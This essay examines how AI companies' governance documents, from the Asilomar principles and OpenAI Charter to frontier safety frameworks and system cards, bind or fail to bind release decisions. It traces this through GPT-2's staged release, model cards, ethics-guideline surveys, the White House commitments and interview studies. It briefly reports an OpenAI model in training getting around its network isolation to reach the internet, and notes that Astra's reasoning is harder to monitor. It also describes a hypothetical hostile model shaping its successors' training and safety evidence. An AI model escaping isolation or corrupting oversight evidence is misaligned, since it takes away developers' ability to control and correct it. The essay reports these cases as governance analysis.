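# Binding AI safety governance documents to product release and deployment decisions

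## Governance documents, the release process and what binding means

Companies that build advanced AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, publish documents describing how they will handle the risks of their systems. These governance documents range from a page of values to long policies with detailed conditions. The companies also have a release process, the series of decisions that takes a model from the start of training to the public. A company can publish safety principles and release a model without anyone checking the model against them. Binding a governance document to release means writing it so that someone must check the model against it and the company must withhold the model if it fails.

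### The kinds of document

Principles are a short list of values, such as fairness and safety, that a company's leadership adopts to tell staff and the public what it stands for. A charter is closer to a founding statement, in which the founders or the board set out the organisation's mission and who it is meant to serve. Principles and charters rarely mention particular models or the tests they must pass.

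A behaviour specification covers how a model should behave, while the other documents mostly cover how the company should. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it sets out how models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts between instructions and behave safely across the range of things users ask. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group drawn from many departments approves the final text. The spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of what current models do, so a model on sale can still fall short of it in places. Anthropic's counterpart is a public constitution for its Claude models.

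A frontier safety framework is a published policy for a developer's most advanced models. It links their most dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, to required safeguards and decisions. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with such a framework. By METR's count, all twelve describe safeguards for deployment, but only nine (all except Cohere, Magic and NVIDIA) state conditions for halting deployment, and eight state conditions for halting development. Company staff draft these policies, and senior management or the board adopts them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer propose changes and the board approves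 them.

A system card is a report on one model that the developer's own staff write and publish when the model is released. It describes the tests they ran, the risks they found and the safeguards they added. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it published a summary, *Safety overview* (2026), that refers readers to the full system card. The summary includes unwelcome findings, such as that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. But because a system card comes out with the model, readers see the evidence only after the company has decided to release it.

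Anthropic also publishes risk reports. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires one every three to six months, whether or not a new model has come out. Each report covers all the company's public models and some that only its staff use. Anthropic must give an overall assessment of the risk and explain whether, and why, the benefits justify it. In-house specialists draft the report, and the chief executive and the designated officer approve it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has sections on unreleased models and on the review of models before staff may use them.

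A safety case is more demanding still, at least in principle. It is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The aviation and nuclear industries hold such arguments to a rigorous standard. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI would like that documentation to amount to a safety case, which it calls an "aspirational north star".

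Some developers now keep a separate document for regulators. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its own approach. The two overlap, but the *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the legal thresholds for computing power.

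### From training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the life of a model into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. A somewhat finer division is useful here because decisions differ in what they involve and in whether they can be reversed.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns patterns from a very large body of text and other data. The result is a file of numbers, called the weights, which anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run. The developer decides when to start, how much computing power to use and what security to have in place. It cannot recover the computing power or undo a theft of the weights, but if the weights have not been stolen, it can still shelve the model before anyone outside has used it.

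The date a company starts training a model can be a safety decision. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported on an essay of 30 November 2026 in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January to strengthen its safeguards. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the same essay as announcing a pause in the general release of new advanced models. These are different decisions, because a company can delay training its next model while still selling the last one, or hold back a finished model while training another.

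Further training, often called post-training, makes the raw model useful. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Developers also use this stage to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests and stay within the limits people set. They decide which tasks to use, what the model can access while it practises, and whether to continue when something goes wrong. A model may be highly capable before this work is complete. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training. Anything such a model does to computers outside the laboratory is hard to undo. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that an OpenAI model in training got around its network isolation on 20 September 2026 and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI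 stopped training and testing its most capable models for eleven days.

METR found that developers typically plan evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. The developer uses these to reach a finding about what the model can do, which may trigger a rule in its framework. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A developer can revise a finding when new evidence comes in. But if its testers miss an ability, the model may go on to wider use with safeguards too weak for it, and the developer may learn of the mistake only through the resulting harm.

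Internal deployment begins when a company's own staff start using the model for practical work. They decide which systems it can access. IT之家 reported that OpenAI employees can give a model access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. The company can withdraw this access immediately, but code the model has already written stays in use until somebody finds a fault in it. Anthropic describes a worse possibility, in which a model with hostile aims uses its position inside an AI company to influence its successors' training and the evidence about their safety. For Astra, OpenAI added an alignment evaluation (a test of whether the model behaves as its developers intend) that can block internal use.

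In a limited release, the developer gives selected outsiders access before the public. They may be paying customers or, as *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) suggests, auditors and expert testers who look for weaknesses. Usually the model stays on the developer's computers and users send it requests. This is a form of what the researcher Toby Shevlane called structured access. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the idea, the developer offers a model's abilities through an interface it controls, so that it can enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access. According to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), the developer can then update or shut down every copy with little disruption if a problem appears.

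General release opens the model to the public, and the form of release affects how much control the developer keeps. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks the options from fully closed to fully open. Near the closed end, the developer hosts the model and can still switch it off, but cannot undo what users have already done with its answers. Towards the open end, people can download the weights. The developer cannot recall those copies, and anyone who has one can remove the safeguards trained into the model. A developer can plan to move towards openness slowly, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and studied possible harms in between. Such plans can fail. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked twelve days after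 the hosted launch.

Developers continue to make deployment decisions after release. A developer may improve the model, connect it to new tools, relax a filter or admit more users, and each time it has to decide whether the earlier test results still apply. Anthropic promises a fresh risk analysis outside the usual schedule when it publicly deploys a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, so somebody at the company must judge what counts as significant. A developer can roll back a bad update to a hosted model, but it cannot make people who have downloaded a model's weights install a better version.

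### Four questions about a rule

Whether a sentence in a governance document binds a developer at any of these points depends on what triggers the rule, what action it requires, who decides, and what follows from a breach. The table compares two invented sentences, one aspirational and one conditional, on these four criteria.

| Question | "We will develop AI responsibly." | "No release at level X until Z has approved safeguard Y." |
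|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rule? | No particular event | A finding that the model is at level X |
| What action does it require? | None that anyone could check | Holding the model back until Y has approval |
| Who decides? | Nobody named | Z |
| What does a breach cost? | Nothing stated, and a breach would be hard to prove | Nothing stated, but a breach would be easy to see |

The conditional sentence makes clear what would count as breaking the rule, but even it does not set a penalty, which has to come from somewhere else.

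Actual documents mix the two types. On the first page of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it is "committed to safely developing and deploying highly capable AI systems", a statement with no trigger and no decision-maker. In a later passage, quoted by METR, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" level of capability until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. This commitment has a trigger and a required action. The answer to the third question matters more than usual here because "sufficiently" has no fixed measure, so how strict the rule is depends on who applies it.

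The required action does not have to be a halt. Anthropic's earlier policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The duty to publish a risk report every three to six months also has a trigger, an action and named people in charge, but Anthropic could meet it in full and still release every model on time. A document can therefore set strict procedures and still leave the release decision to judgement.

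### Where the cost of a breach comes from

A policy can bind through internal authority, where a person or body inside the company can stop work by refusing approval. Anthropic makes a designated officer responsible for approving relevant development and deployment decisions, and it lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously. An executive who ignored the policy would have to answer to the board. But the board can also change the policy, so internal authority protects a rule only as long as the company's leaders want to keep it.

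Public reputation binds a company through the risk of embarrassment and of losing the trust of customers, employees and governments. Anthropic openly relies on it for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals against which it publicly grades itself. The research institute GovAI notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic says missing these goals would "reflect poorly" on it, but also makes clear that they are not hard commitments. Reputation depends on outsiders being able to see a failure. Anthropic has committed to commissioning a third-party review about once a year, which will examine whether it followed its own main procedures but not whether the results were safe.

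Law adds consequences that a company cannot waive. A state can impose a duty directly, or it can require a developer to keep its own promises, as California does by requiring large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The state can then go to court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI over safety failures in November 2026. A promise's legal weight depends partly on which document it is in. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework" and addresses statutory requirements in separate compliance documents, so similar sentences in the two kinds of document may differ considerably in legal weight.

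## How governance documents grew up outside the release process, 2016 to 2023

Between 2016 and the summer of 2023, AI developers mostly made release decisions separately from the documents that stated their values. They have since revised or set aside several of those documents, and frontier safety frameworks began to appear only in September 2023. In a few cases, a document or an internal review did affect a release. OpenAI's nine-month release of GPT-2 has the fullest public record of these.

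### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to humanity from new technologies, brought together AI researchers from universities and companies at Asilomar in California. According to New Atlas' *Move over Asimov*, the institute asked the attendees beforehand how AI development should be managed, turned their answers into a list of candidate principles, and kept the 23 on which 90 percent of the scientists at the meeting agreed.

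The fifth Asilomar principle addresses racing: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." The twenty-second, as published on the Future of Life Institute's website, calls for "strict safety and control measures" on systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could escalate quickly. It identifies the kind of system that needs these measures, but not what the measures are or who should decide whether a system qualifies. None of the 23 principles mentions product launches, and researchers who signed them took on no duty to check anything against the list when their employers released a model.

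The list gathered 5,720 signatures by the Future of Life Institute's count. After that, people mainly used it as a reference for their own statements. A resolution introduced in the California legislature in 2023 (text on LegiScan) lists the principles one by one. In March of that year, the institute made a much more specific demand in an open letter, which called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

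### Google's principles and the first company reviews

Google wrote its principles under pressure from its staff. The company had developed AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that analysed drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking the chief executive to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the following month (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). Google published the principles on 7 June.

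Google listed seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people, and four kinds of application it would not pursue. It called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". Some of the text was concrete enough for a manager to apply to a proposed contract. Google said it would not design or deploy weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, or surveillance tools that violate internationally accepted norms.

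The passages on safety are looser. Google promised to test its technologies in constrained environments "in appropriate cases", but did not define those cases. Where it saw a material risk of harm, it would go ahead only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The text names no person or committee to make these judgements, and no stage before launch when they were required.

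Google's principles did not name reviewers, but in December 2018 the company described an internal review structure. A responsible innovation team made the first assessment of each project, senior specialists advised on it, and a council of executives handled the hardest cases. Google reported more than 100 completed reviews and said it had held back a general-purpose facial recognition service while it worked through the policy questions. The principles affected a product decision in that case, although outsiders had only Google's account of it.

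Microsoft built a comparable process for what it called sensitive uses. Staff had to refer a project for review if it could seriously affect a person's legal position or opportunities in life, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. In April 2019 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had refused to supply a California police agency with facial recognition for officers' cars and body cameras.

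Both companies reviewed proposed uses. This approach suits a product with one purpose and a known customer, because a reviewer can ask, for example, what the police intend to do with a face-matching tool. It is harder to apply to a general language model, because the developer does not know most of its uses in advance. Neither company's published criteria set a level of capability at which a model could not be released.

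In April 2024, Google's principles page still listed, under its own heading, the applications the company would not pursue. In February 2025, Google published revised principles without the list, dropping its explicit pledges on weapons and surveillance.

### The OpenAI Charter

OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory, published its Charter in April 2018. Much of the Charter is broad, such as the statement that the organisation's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but one promise is far more exact. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If another project that shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". It gave "a better-than-even chance of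 success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

The promise had a trigger and a required action, which was unusual for 2018, but it did not name anyone to decide whether a rival was close enough to AGI and whether its values were acceptable. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements. The promise also applied to a situation that might never arise, so it gave a team preparing an ordinary product launch nothing to check.

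In 2019, OpenAI repeated the commitment when it set up a company that could take investors' money, saying it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if its investors received reduced payouts or none. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had issued new principles without the commitment to step aside, though the company still had the old Charter on its website in June.

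### GPT-2, a release in stages

Another sentence in the Charter did influence a release. In it, OpenAI wrote that it expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". When OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, *Better language models and their implications* (2019) quoted that sentence in explaining why the company would release only a much smaller version. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse and spam.

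*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on the process, describes what followed. OpenAI published four versions of the model in order of size, from the one with the fewest parameters (the adjustable values that a model learns in training) to the one with the most.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI did alongside |
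|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Withheld the larger models, the dataset and the training code |
| May | 355 million | Published sample outputs from all four sizes and shared the two largest models with selected partners |
| August | 774 million | Published the first version of its report |
| November | 1.5 billion | Published a tool for detecting GPT-2's text and a model card |

The early announcements gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, figures that OpenAI later corrected.

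OpenAI spaced out the releases of GPT-2 to see what people did with each size before it published the next, because larger models produce coherent text more easily. Its staff watched online forums for signs of misuse, and four universities and institutes studied the model under legal agreements. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text on a ten-point scale. The largest model scored 6.91, against 6.72 for the next size down and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version. OpenAI said that the small difference between the two largest models made it more inclined to release the full model.

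Terrorism specialists at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 percent of the largest model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. But the company had found no strong evidence of misuse, and withholding the model by then protected less than it had in February, because students had already replicated GPT-2 and other groups had released larger models since August. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that motivated people could reproduce the work whether or not OpenAI published it.

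The nine-month delay is the largest effect on a release that the public record shows for any document from this period, but OpenAI had not bound itself to anything. In August it said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change its plan for the largest one, but it never stated how bad a finding would have to be. In November it therefore had no set threshold for withholding the model. It weighed the mixed evidence and released the model, partly, it said, to give other developers an example of a completed staged release. OpenAI had openly called its February decision to withhold the model an experiment, writing at the time, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

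A few other developers took a similar approach. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington released their text generator, GROVER, in stages. Salesforce drew on a draft review process from the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society body, when it decided to publish its model CTRL. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* reports that some researchers disputed OpenAI's choice and others recommended the method.

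One weakness of the arrangement was that OpenAI chose who could study the unreleased models. Outside experts in such a programme may hesitate to publish an embarrassing result if the developer can end their access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose the people and organisations to receive early access instead. The developer would still have made the final decision to release.

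### Model cards

The model card that OpenAI published with GPT-2 followed a recent proposal in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), a paper by Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them researchers at Google. They recommended that developers publish a one- or two-page record with each model they release. They were responding to cases in which users learned of a system's failings only when it failed them. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face, and she and her collaborators later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

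A card states who made the model, what it is for and what it should not be used for. It reports how well the model performs for groups defined by characteristics such as age, sex and skin type, and by combinations of them, since an average can hide a high error rate in one group. Other sections cover the test data, the training data where the developer can disclose it, ethical considerations and caveats. The paper includes example cards for two models, one that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments.

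Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards to help software companies compare models before building on one, and to help people harmed by a model seek a remedy. They assumed throughout that the developer would release the model. Their proposal sets no error rate too high for release, makes nobody responsible for approving the card, and lets developers tailor the sections and withhold proprietary details. A developer could therefore report poor results for one group of people and still release the model on schedule.

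Within those limits, the idea was successful. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards and found that they had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded the models. The practice also continues in today's system cards.

### The wave of ethics guidelines

By 2019 hundreds of organisations were issuing or discussing statements of AI ethics, and researchers had begun to count the statements. In *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines, 88 percent of them released after 2016. Private companies had produced 19 and government agencies 18. The 84 include the Asilomar principles, the OpenAI Charter and Google's principles.

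Five principles appeared in more than half of the 84 documents, but none appeared in all of them. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. However, the documents differed on what these words meant and how to act on them. Few defined responsibility, for example, and those that assigned it variously named developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry. Data protection offices and nonprofits were the main advocates of audits as a way to achieve transparency, while companies made most of the proposals for technical solutions.

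Jobin and colleagues concluded that the guidelines "fail to establish a full correspondence between principles and actionable requirements", but they did not count how many documents included a means of enforcement. *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020) reported that only a fraction of the more than 160 guidelines compiled by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research and advocacy group, included enforcement mechanisms. *Analysis calls for practical approach to regulate ethical aspects of AI*, from CEPIS, a European federation of computing societies, puts the number at ten.

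Even among the 21 documents that AlgorithmWatch's *Ethical AI guidelines* identified as voluntary commitments or quality seals, only three mentioned any oversight or quality control. AlgorithmWatch cautioned that the other 18 organisations may have had procedures that they did not describe in public. Google, for example, had a review council that its principles did not mention. The inventory grew to 173 guidelines before AlgorithmWatch stopped maintaining it.

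### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies had agreed to voluntary commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's text of the commitments, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), states that developers are responsible for establishing that a product is safe before they release it.

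Two of the eight commitments, unlike the earlier principles, applied specifically to launches. The companies would arrange red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system do harm, "for all major public releases of new models within scope". The testing would cover biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks and a model's ability to copy itself, among other things. The companies would also publish a report on each significant new public release, with the safety evaluations and the results of the tests they had used to judge whether it was fit to deploy.

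On paper, the companies could therefore no longer launch a model without testing and a report. But they had not agreed on any test result that would delay a release, or on who would decide whether a model was fit. Fortune (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The administration itself described the commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

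The July version also had a gap in scope, because any commitment that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry's current best, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that trailed the leaders could release its strongest model yet without a duty to test it. The September version closed much of this gap by comparing a new model with the company's own most advanced one.

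Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the companies had done. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each, using only what the companies had publicly disclosed by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

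The average company satisfied 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73, while Apple scored lowest with 13. The weakest area was the security of model weights, on which 11 companies scored zero. The paper gives the average for this area as 17 percent in its summary and 22.9 percent in its results, and the individual company scores it describes fit the lower figure. The second-lowest average was 34 percent, for rewarding outsiders who report problems. The highest was 92 percent, for labelling AI-generated audio and images, partly because companies that made no such material received the points automatically.

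These scores measure disclosure. Wang and colleagues point out that a company may have kept a commitment without publishing the evidence, and that it may have had good reason not to publish details of its weight security. They also gave credit for a constructive step even where the company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because of its work with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

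One indicator came close to measuring who could affect a release. The companies had promised to empower their trust and safety teams, and the researchers looked for a named team with adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection met the standard, partly because they had built trust and safety assessments into their pre-launch process. OpenAI did not meet it, despite ranking first overall, and neither did Microsoft, despite reviewing sensitive uses. Even a perfect score would not have shown that a company had held back a model, because none of the 30 indicators required it.

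The companies intended the commitments to stay in effect until regulation covered substantially the same issues. The White House later rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI, but nobody formally withdrew the commitments.

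## Why the documents stayed separate from product decisions

There are five common explanations for why AI companies published principles and then made release decisions without them. The staff responsible for ethics did not control launches. The principles were too general to decide a case, and nobody had tests that could trigger a rule. Companies stood to lose money and market position if they delayed a release, and precise promises created legal risk. These explanations are compatible, but the evidence for them is uneven. Researchers have interviewed dozens of people about who controls launches, while the legal explanation rests mostly on inference.

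### Who controlled the launch

Three groups of researchers interviewed people whose work was to make technology companies act on their stated values. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people at companies with offices in California and more than 1,000 employees. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations, most of them in the United States. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, including four who worked in machine learning without an ethics role.

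Ali and colleagues' interviewees said that product managers controlled a project's money, people and time. An ethics specialist who wanted a new dataset or a fairness test had to ask them for it, and often met resistance if the request might delay the launch. Teams often asked for an ethics review after training the model, when little time was left to change anything. Reviews at the design stage went better, but the specialists had no authority to require them. A former ethics worker said that no vice-president would support her team in "getting in the way of somebody's product launch". Academics had repeatedly criticised one part of a company for racial bias in its algorithms. A director there said he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team because each product team had its own standards and launch reviews.

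Many of the people doing this work had no formal role from which to object. Of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed, 14 worked on their initiatives alone, and 11 did so as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Several organisations set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use. Most interviewees hoped that their companies would one day require a review before releasing a new feature. At a workshop on the study's early findings, several groups proposed a power to veto an AI system without being overruled.

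Specialists without authority depended on personal relationships, so frequent reorganisations made their work harder. An intern told Ali and colleagues that his team had three bosses in three months.

These interviews are better evidence about who could stop a launch than about who wrote the principles. Metcalf and colleagues report that corporate boards issued some of them, so the divide was not simply between ethics staff who wrote the texts and product teams who ignored them. The samples may also lean towards frustrated people. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 professionals, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Successful objections are harder to find because, as Metcalf and colleagues note, companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch. A few of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees did work at organisations with regular reviews,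 and Google's review council held back a facial recognition service. Most of the interviews concerned problems such as unfair bias, and a company might treat a risk of mass casualties differently.

### Principles too general to decide a case

Even a reviewer with real authority would have needed a text that distinguished acceptable models from unacceptable ones. Rakova and colleagues, citing the data ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, found the published guidelines unclear on how to apply them in practice, as did Jobin and colleagues. A social scientist who had worked at two large companies told Ali and colleagues that it was hard to win support when neither the law nor the research settled what fairness meant for a machine learning system. When a text does not settle a case, people decide it on other grounds. One interviewee told Metcalf and colleagues that a negotiation over whether a client's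 project fitted his organisation's goals had really been about "the mechanics and politics".

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether a general text changes what developers choose, using the code of a professional society, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a fictional company as lead developer. A randomly assigned group of 29 students and 49 professionals read that the company's culture rested on the ACM code and saw a short version of it, with a link to the full text. The others read only that the culture rested on strong ethical standards.

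Everyone then responded to 11 short scenarios by choosing between two actions or answering that they were unsure. Most of the scenarios came from dilemmas that programmers had described on an online forum. They covered topics like collecting user data and being honest with customers, and two resembled recent scandals. In one of these, a developer could finish the work by taking company code home on a personal hard drive or by staying late at the office.

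McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups' answers to any scenario, for students or for professionals. The result did not change when they counted only those students in the code group who had opened the full code or spent at least thirty seconds on the background page. Of the 105 professionals, 100 said that ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation, so indifference to ethics does not obviously explain the result.

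Knowing about a real scandal did seem to matter. Nineteen students recognised a scenario based on Volkswagen, which had programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions only during inspections. None of the nineteen said they would write such software, and students who did not mention the scandal were significantly more willing to. Other differences between the two groups could explain this result.

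The experiment measured only what people said they would do when given two options, and real decisions rarely come with only two. The samples were also small enough to miss a moderate effect. In a scenario about the duty to report a problem, for example, 71 percent of professionals with the code chose the first option, against 59 percent without it, a gap the researchers could not distinguish from chance. The comparison group had also read that the company valued ethics, so the experiment tested what the code added to that message. Several earlier studies in other fields found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, while others found no effect.

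The result is a reason to doubt that a company can change decisions by circulating a list of values. The experiment did not test whether a rule works when someone other than the developer checks for compliance and can refuse to approve a launch.

### No test to trigger a rule

Engineers who wanted to comply sometimes asked for a threshold, and often nobody could give them one. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees recalled that when ethics specialists gave engineers software for comparing a model's performance across demographic groups, the engineers replied, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" The engineers could measure the differences between groups, but no law or company policy had set a threshold. Most of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees also said they lacked measures that captured the effect of their work, and some thought misleading measures were more dangerous than missing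 ones.

Developers had no good test for the most dangerous capabilities. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the example of a model that might guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR in 2023 on the idea of frontier safety frameworks, describes an ideal experiment in which novices with basic equipment would try to produce and release a weapon, some with the model and some without, and researchers would compare their success. Nobody could run this experiment safely. Researchers could substitute a harmless organism that presents similar difficulties, but such a study is slow and expensive.

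Developers therefore mostly used simpler tests, such as questions about chemistry and biology. A model that answers badly is unlikely to be able to replace an expert adviser. A good score is much weaker evidence that a model could do so, because answering questions is easier than guiding someone through laboratory work. Testers can also underestimate a model if they do not give it the right prompts, tools or further training, and overestimate it if it has memorised similar questions.

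Risk assessment in older industries is narrower. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, notes that risk assessment at a nuclear plant concentrates on events that could damage the reactor core and release radioactivity, and that drug regulators generally require studies of a drug's effects on health measures chosen in advance. AI developers had to consider many more kinds of harm, some with no past incidents from which to estimate a frequency.

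The lack of tests explains why companies did not write rules about dangerous capabilities before 2023, but it does not fully explain why the documents stayed separate from product decisions. A company could have required a named person to review every model before launch without having such a test. By 2019 Google and Microsoft were already reviewing proposed uses of their technology without a numerical threshold. The explanation also applies less well now that developers have tests that can trigger a rule, as OpenAI's finding on Astra did in August 2026.

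### The cost of delay

Staff had personal reasons to launch on time. An interviewee told Metcalf and colleagues that technology companies reward employees for revenue, launches and the time people spend on a product. Ali and colleagues heard that executives set launch dates to beat investors' expectations, and that quarterly goals took priority over good intentions. A doctoral student who had interned at a company that depended on user engagement said his team had to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving a feature alone than by slowing it down. He never saw anyone find evidence that strong, and the company kept prioritizing engagement.

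Competition adds to the pressure, because a company that holds back alone may lose customers to one that does not. An executive made this complaint to Metcalf and colleagues in 2019 about following rules that did not formally exist. Anthropic made a similar argument in February 2026, when it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's summary, Anthropic said that slowing down to add safeguards while others did not would leave it behind and could let less responsible developers take the lead.

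Anthropic also described an incentive problem in its earlier policy. If the company found that a model had reached a higher capability threshold, it would have had to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause, so it had a reason not to make that finding. A conditional rule can therefore shift commercial pressure from the release decision to the judgement that triggers the rule.

These accounts come from people who felt the pressure, and they do not measure what a delay costs. Companies sometimes had financial reasons for caution, too. Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees argued to their employers that it was much cheaper to fix a problem before launch than afterwards. A conditional rule also gives a company that wants to launch on time a commercial reason to pay for safety work early, as long as it expects to follow the rule. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that its security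 team and others had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of completing the next level of safeguards before it had models that needed them.

### Legal caution

A court or regulator can compare a company's conduct with a precise promise, so a cautious lawyer may prefer "we aim to" over "we will not". Companies keep legal advice confidential, so it is difficult to show that this concern shaped the AI principles. Karnofsky explains that he wrote his own sample commitment to keep it free of the "commercial, legal, or other objectives" that could affect a corporate policy. His explanation suggests that legal aims influence what companies publish, but he does not identify a promise that a lawyer weakened.

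Metcalf and colleagues cite a 2018 financial disclosure in which Alphabet, Google's parent company, warned investors that AI products could raise ethical and legal challenges that might reduce its revenue. The warning protects the company by disclosing a risk, but it does not commit the company to withholding any product.

Legal exposure can also push companies to act. Rakova and colleagues' interviewees named legal compliance as one of the few things that moved their organisations to act, and an interviewee in Metcalf and colleagues' study said that boards and general counsels paid attention partly because some countries could hold them liable. Fear of liability may therefore discourage a company from making a voluntary promise but encourage it to comply once the law imposes a duty.

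### The defence of loose and revisable texts

Keeping early documents loose was also defensible, because a rule written too soon can address the wrong danger. If OpenAI had bound itself in February 2019 never to release a model that could write convincing fake news, the rule would still have blocked the full GPT-2 in November, although the case for withholding it had weakened by then. Metcalf and colleagues, who are critical of the industry, worry that staff who complete a fixed checklist may believe they have dealt with ethics and stop looking for harms that the list omits.

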